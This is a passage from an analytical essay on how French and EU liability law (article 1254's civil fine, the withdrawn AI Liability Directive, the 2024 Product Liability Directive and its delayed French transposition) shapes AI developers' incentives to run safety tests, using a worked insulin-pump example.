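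In the case of the four developers, an association therefore does not need to answer the hardest question, whether the company was careless, cynical or sincere, provided that leaving out the test breached a legal or contractual duty. It does need to find out about the omission before the accident, perhaps from an employee or a regulator.

An order protects users directly but does little to deter the company from skipping the test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a court orders the test in time. If it does, the company pays the €2 million it should have spent earlier; otherwise, it faces €1 million in expected damages. Skipping the test therefore costs it €1.5 million on average, which is still less than running it voluntarily. The court also cannot impose the civil fine if the order prevents all harm, because article 1254 requires the breach to have caused some.

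Group actions for compensation could also change the incentive, by raising q. They can now cover any kind of loss, and outside funders can pay for them as long as the funders do not influence the case against the victims' interests. If such an action doubled the share that victims recover from 20% to 40%, expected damages alone would equal the cost of the test. But victims still have to opt in, and the collective procedure for settling their claims excludes bodily injury, so even if the court decides once that the pump company is liable, the company has to compensate each injured user individually.

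### Punitive damages without malice

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different use of punishment. He argues that compensation cannot deter AI disasters so large that no developer or insurer could pay for them. Courts should therefore, he proposes, award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal such a risk, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness.

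Suppose the pump software has a 10% chance of causing a €50 million accident and also a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would leave €5 billion of losses unpaid. The expected unpaid loss is €5 million. To make the company bear it in advance, a court would divide that amount by 10% and add the result, €50 million, to the damages after the smaller accident. The added amount depends on the risk the company took, not on its state of mind or what it gained.

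Under article 1254, the company would be fined at most €10 million for the same accident if it had knowingly skipped a required test to save €2 million, and nothing if it had sincerely misjudged the danger. Weil's rule would also apply to the sincere developer, giving it a reason to look for dangers that nobody yet understands. But the rule works only if smaller accidents happen first and judges can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred. An error in that estimate could greatly change the amount added, since the right addition would be €5 million, not €50 million, if the true probability were one in ten thousand. By contrast, a French court applying article 1254 can at least try to work out from the company's accounts how much it saved.

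## What French and EU liability rules make AI developers pay for

The civil fine punishes only deliberate faults, so most of what an AI developer pays after an accident will be ordinary compensation. How much it pays depends largely on what victims have to prove. On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed two new directives on liability for products and AI (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l’IA*). The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who had to prove a fault, but the Commission later withdrew it. The Product Liability Directive, which is now law, covers claims that need no proof of fault.

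### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The proposal left each country to define fault and was meant to make fault easier to prove. If someone had a plausible claim that a "high-risk" AI system had harmed them, a court could have ordered the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

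The proposal also contained a fairly narrow presumption of causation. In an AI case, the company's fault has to lead to a wrong output, and that output has to cause the harm. If the claimant proved the fault and showed that the output caused the harm, the court could have presumed that the fault led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. A diabetic patient would still have had to prove that a wrong dose caused the collapse, but not how a missing test led the software to choose that dose.

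The Commission wanted these rules to influence conduct as well as compensation. Its proposal described effective civil liability as an additional incentive for everyone involved with AI systems to meet their obligations. It also let member states keep rules that were more favourable to victims.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, because it foresaw no agreement on it. The formal withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. EU law therefore has no general liability regime specific to AI. In the absence of one, national courts are dividing liability between the designers and users of AI case by case, as described in LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?*

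The best argument for the proposal was that it would have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as job applicants whom a recruitment system rejects because of their sex. Opponents thought it would burden innovation, especially on top of the EU's AI Act and the new product rules.

The innovation objection has some economic logic. Suppose the pump software is expected to cause €5 million of harm that no test can prevent. Selling it would earn the company €4 million before damages and save hospitals €10 million in emergency care. The launch would bring society a net gain of €9 million, but a company that pays for all the harm and receives none of the hospitals' savings would lose €1 million, so it would cancel. If it had to pay for only 20% of the harm, it would expect to pay €1 million in damages and would go ahead.

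However, that same 20% leads the company to skip any worthwhile test. A public grant for useful devices would encourage the launch without rewarding carelessness. The company may also be able to raise its price, since users should be willing to pay more for a pump whose maker will compensate them.

### Software and AI as products

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the other proposal in October 2024 as *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Its stated aims are a well-functioning internal market and a high level of consumer protection. The recitals in its preamble justify liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology.

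Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of an e-book or to mere source code. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A pump maker that builds such software into its product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

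A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The public can expect a high level of safety from a medical device that keeps people alive, and a court may find one defective merely because it comes from the same production series as another that has already proved defective. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every imaginable side effect or by pointing to the unpredictability of machine learning. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

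The victim can often choose whom to sue. If one company supplies defective software and another builds it into a pump, each is liable for the whole loss. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. These rules make the victim more likely to find a defendant who can pay.

Liability does not always put pressure on the developer. The pump maker may agree not to reclaim any damages from a small software company. The software company remains liable to victims, but if they all sue the larger pump maker, the software company pays nothing. The pump maker then has the financial reason to insist on the €2 million safety test, but it may be less able than the software company to judge whether the test is any good.

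### Updates and later discoveries

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive restricts this defence for software, because the manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. The manufacturer is therefore liable for defects that arise later from an update or a machine-learning algorithm. It is also liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needs to remain safe, but not if the owner fails to install one. If a hacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation.

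This gives a developer a reason to keep working on safety after launch. Suppose the pump company discovers a new danger with a 5% chance of causing €20 million in losses, and could remove it with a €300,000 update. The expected loss is €1 million, so the update would cost the company less than the expected compensation if victims would recover more than 30% of their losses. If the company could escape such claims because the danger arose after the sale, even a cheap update would cost it more than doing nothing.

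The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, so a company could try to reduce its liability by selling software that it cannot change. This would be risky because the company would remain liable for every flaw present at launch and would have no cheap way to fix them.

Under a separate defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced accessible scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A manager who avoids commissioning a report that might reveal a danger may escape the civil fine, which requires deliberate fault, but this is no defence to a product claim. A developer who sincerely thought further tests were unnecessary is also liable if an available test would have revealed the defect.

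This defence matters more for AI than for most products because researchers keep discovering new ways models can fail. A developer that controls its system through updates has to keep up with these discoveries. But the defence also weakens the incentive to make them, since a company that invents and publishes a better test may remove the defence for its own products as well as everyone else's. Countries can exclude the defence for specific types of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest.

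Liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, even if it comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning.

### Proving a defect

The directive leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lightens it. Houlié's written question to the French justice minister, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, explains that a claimant with a plausible case can obtain evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

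If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. For example, a developer that omits a required log of the system's operation, whether to save money or to avoid creating evidence, makes it easier for victims to win.

The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes. It decides what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases, and the first patients to sue over a new AI system will have few to cite. Later claimants should find typical harm easier to prove, partly because member states must publish final appeal judgments on product liability.

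A further presumption applies in the most complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the product was probably defective, that the defect probably caused the harm, or both. The recitals mention innovative medical devices and machine learning among the reasons proof may be too difficult. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works, or even which of its features make it hard to explain.

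The company can rebut all these presumptions, which gives it another reason to run the safety test and keep the results. A good result could help show that the illness, rather than the pump, caused a particular collapse, though it would not excuse a pump that was actually defective. Without test results, the company may have to pay for harm its product did not cause.

### When the safety test pays

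In the safety-test case, running the test costs the company less than skipping it if the company expects to pay more than 40% of the loss, since 40% × 10% × €50 million equals the test's €2 million cost.

Three factors determine whether a solvent company reaches this threshold: the share of the loss that the law covers, the share of the covered loss that victims claim, and the share of the claimed amount that they win. Multiplying the three gives q, the share of the total loss that the company pays.

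| Situation | Covered | Claimed | Won | q | Expected damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new rules of proof | 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% | €1 million |
| Claimants win twice as much | 100% | 50% | 80% | 40% | €2 million |
| The law excludes a tenth of the loss | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% | €1.8 million |
| More victims also claim | 90% | 60% | 80% | 43.2% | €2.16 million |

These percentages are invented, but they show that better rules of proof may not be enough. Even if the presumptions doubled the share of claims that succeed, the company would only just break even on the test. The presumptions also don't help users who never sue or the victims of a company that cannot pay.

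The directive does remove some obstacles that kept q low. Kowalski (2026) notes in a report for the Paris Bar, *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, that the directive abolishes the minimum threshold for property damage, which France had set at €500. Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit their liability by contract, and national law cannot cap it.

### Losses outside the directive

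Under the directive, individuals but not companies can recover for death, bodily injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. They can also recover for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the destruction of data that they do not use for work at all. Compensation for an injury includes lost earnings and, where national law allows it, pain and suffering. Individuals cannot bring a product claim for purely economic loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination alone.

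For many AI developers, the losses their products are most likely to cause are excluded from product liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Suppose a faulty agent makes bad payments that cost its users €50 million. Because the users have no product liability claim, even a 10% risk of that loss gives the developer no reason under this regime to spend €100,000 on a test. Any incentive has to come from contract law, fault claims, regulators or customers who take their business elsewhere.

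### The delay in France

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to enact the directive in national law. In December 2025, Houlié asked the minister when the government would bring a bill before Parliament, and whether it would be part of the long-promised reform of civil liability. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* reports that France had not begun legislative work by the end of that month, and describes a delay as realistic.

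On 27 January 2026, the justice ministry sent the Paris Bar a draft that would amend the Civil Code's chapter on defective products, add the new rules of proof and keep the victim's right to sue on other grounds. Kowalski found the draft broadly faithful to the directive but criticised it for not expressly covering medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of non-professional data, or companies whose software becomes a component of someone else's product.

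The last omission matters most for prevention, because a software supplier that is unsure whether victims can sue it directly has less reason to pay for testing. Kowalski also argues that clear liability would help suppliers and manufacturers anticipate their risks and divide them by contract.

On 25 November 2026 the economy minister presented a bill to adapt French law to EU rules in fields including consumer protection and health, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* says the bill has 52 articles and lists the AI Act, foreign investment and environmental crime among their subjects, but not product liability. Parliament had still not adopted the government's previous bill of this kind. Even if the new bill transposes the directive, Parliament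 is very unlikely to pass it within two weeks.

Even if France transposes the directive late, victims cannot invoke it directly against a company, because an EU directive cannot by itself impose obligations on private parties. French judges must still interpret existing French law in line with the directive as far as they can without contradicting what that law clearly provides. They could probably treat software as a product, since the Civil Code already applies to movable goods in general. They can also already infer causation from circumstances. It would be harder for them to read into the Code an obligation that has no basis in French law.

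Someone who loses money because France was late may be able to sue the state under a principle from the EU Court of Justice's 1991 *Francovich* ruling. Taxpayers would pay the victim's compensation, so the lawsuit would not make the developer more careful.

### Fault claims and the civil fine

Once France transposes the directive, it cannot make this regime stricter or more lenient, except where the directive allows it. This full harmonisation is meant to stop differences between national rules from distorting competition and trade. France could not, for example, add purely economic losses to the product regime or award double damages under it.

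But under the directive, victims keep any rights they have in national law on grounds other than a product defect, such as contract or fault. A claimant who relies on article 1240 has to prove more, but can seek compensation for losses that the directive excludes. Fault also matters for preventing harm because it can lead to the civil fine.

Suppose the pump company's engineers report, after launch, that the software sometimes doubles a dose. Managers calculate that a recall would cost too much and keep selling the pump, and several users are injured. The users can claim compensation on the basis of the defect alone. They can also argue that the company was at fault for continuing to sell a product it knew was dangerous. If the court agrees, the prosecutor can request the civil fine, arguing that the company committed this fault deliberately to avoid paying for a recall.

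Disclosure could supply some of the evidence prosecutors would otherwise lack. A test report that proves the defect may also show that managers knew about it. However, a victim who relies only on the defect need not investigate the managers' motives, and a court may refuse a request for budget papers that do not help prove the defect or causation. The directive may therefore leave some deliberate faults undiscovered, because it makes compensation available without proof of fault.

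### Liability instead of regulation

One argument for deterrent liability is that it could allow lighter regulation before a product goes on sale. Developers usually know their systems better than regulators. If developers expected to pay for the harm they caused, lawmakers would not need to prescribe every test, and developers could choose the precautions that prevented the most harm for the money.

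This works only if developers expect to pay. In the safety-test case, they would have to expect to pay more than 40% of the loss. Liability also works poorly when the harm is irreversible or exceeds the company's assets.

Regulation also makes liability more effective. A breach of a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption of defect, so a rule requiring the €2 million test would help the victims of a company that skipped it. If lawmakers repealed the rule because they thought liability was enough, those victims would lose the presumption, q would fall, and the company would have less reason to run the test voluntarily.

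### A presumption for cultural works

French senators applied a similar technique to copyright in a bill filed in December 2025. Authors and publishers often suspect that a company has trained an AI model on their works but cannot see the training data. Under the bill as filed, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication, such as the model's output, made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

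The senators hoped this would encourage developers to negotiate licences before anyone sued. Suppose a licence costs €2 million and full damages for unlicensed use would be €5 million. A developer that expects rights holders to prove only a fifth of that use expects to pay €1 million in damages, so it saves €1 million by not buying the licence. If the presumption raises the proportion to a half, expected damages rise to €2.5 million and the licence becomes cheaper. A developer that has not used the works also gains a reason to keep good records of its training data, because it may need them to prove that it did not use the works.
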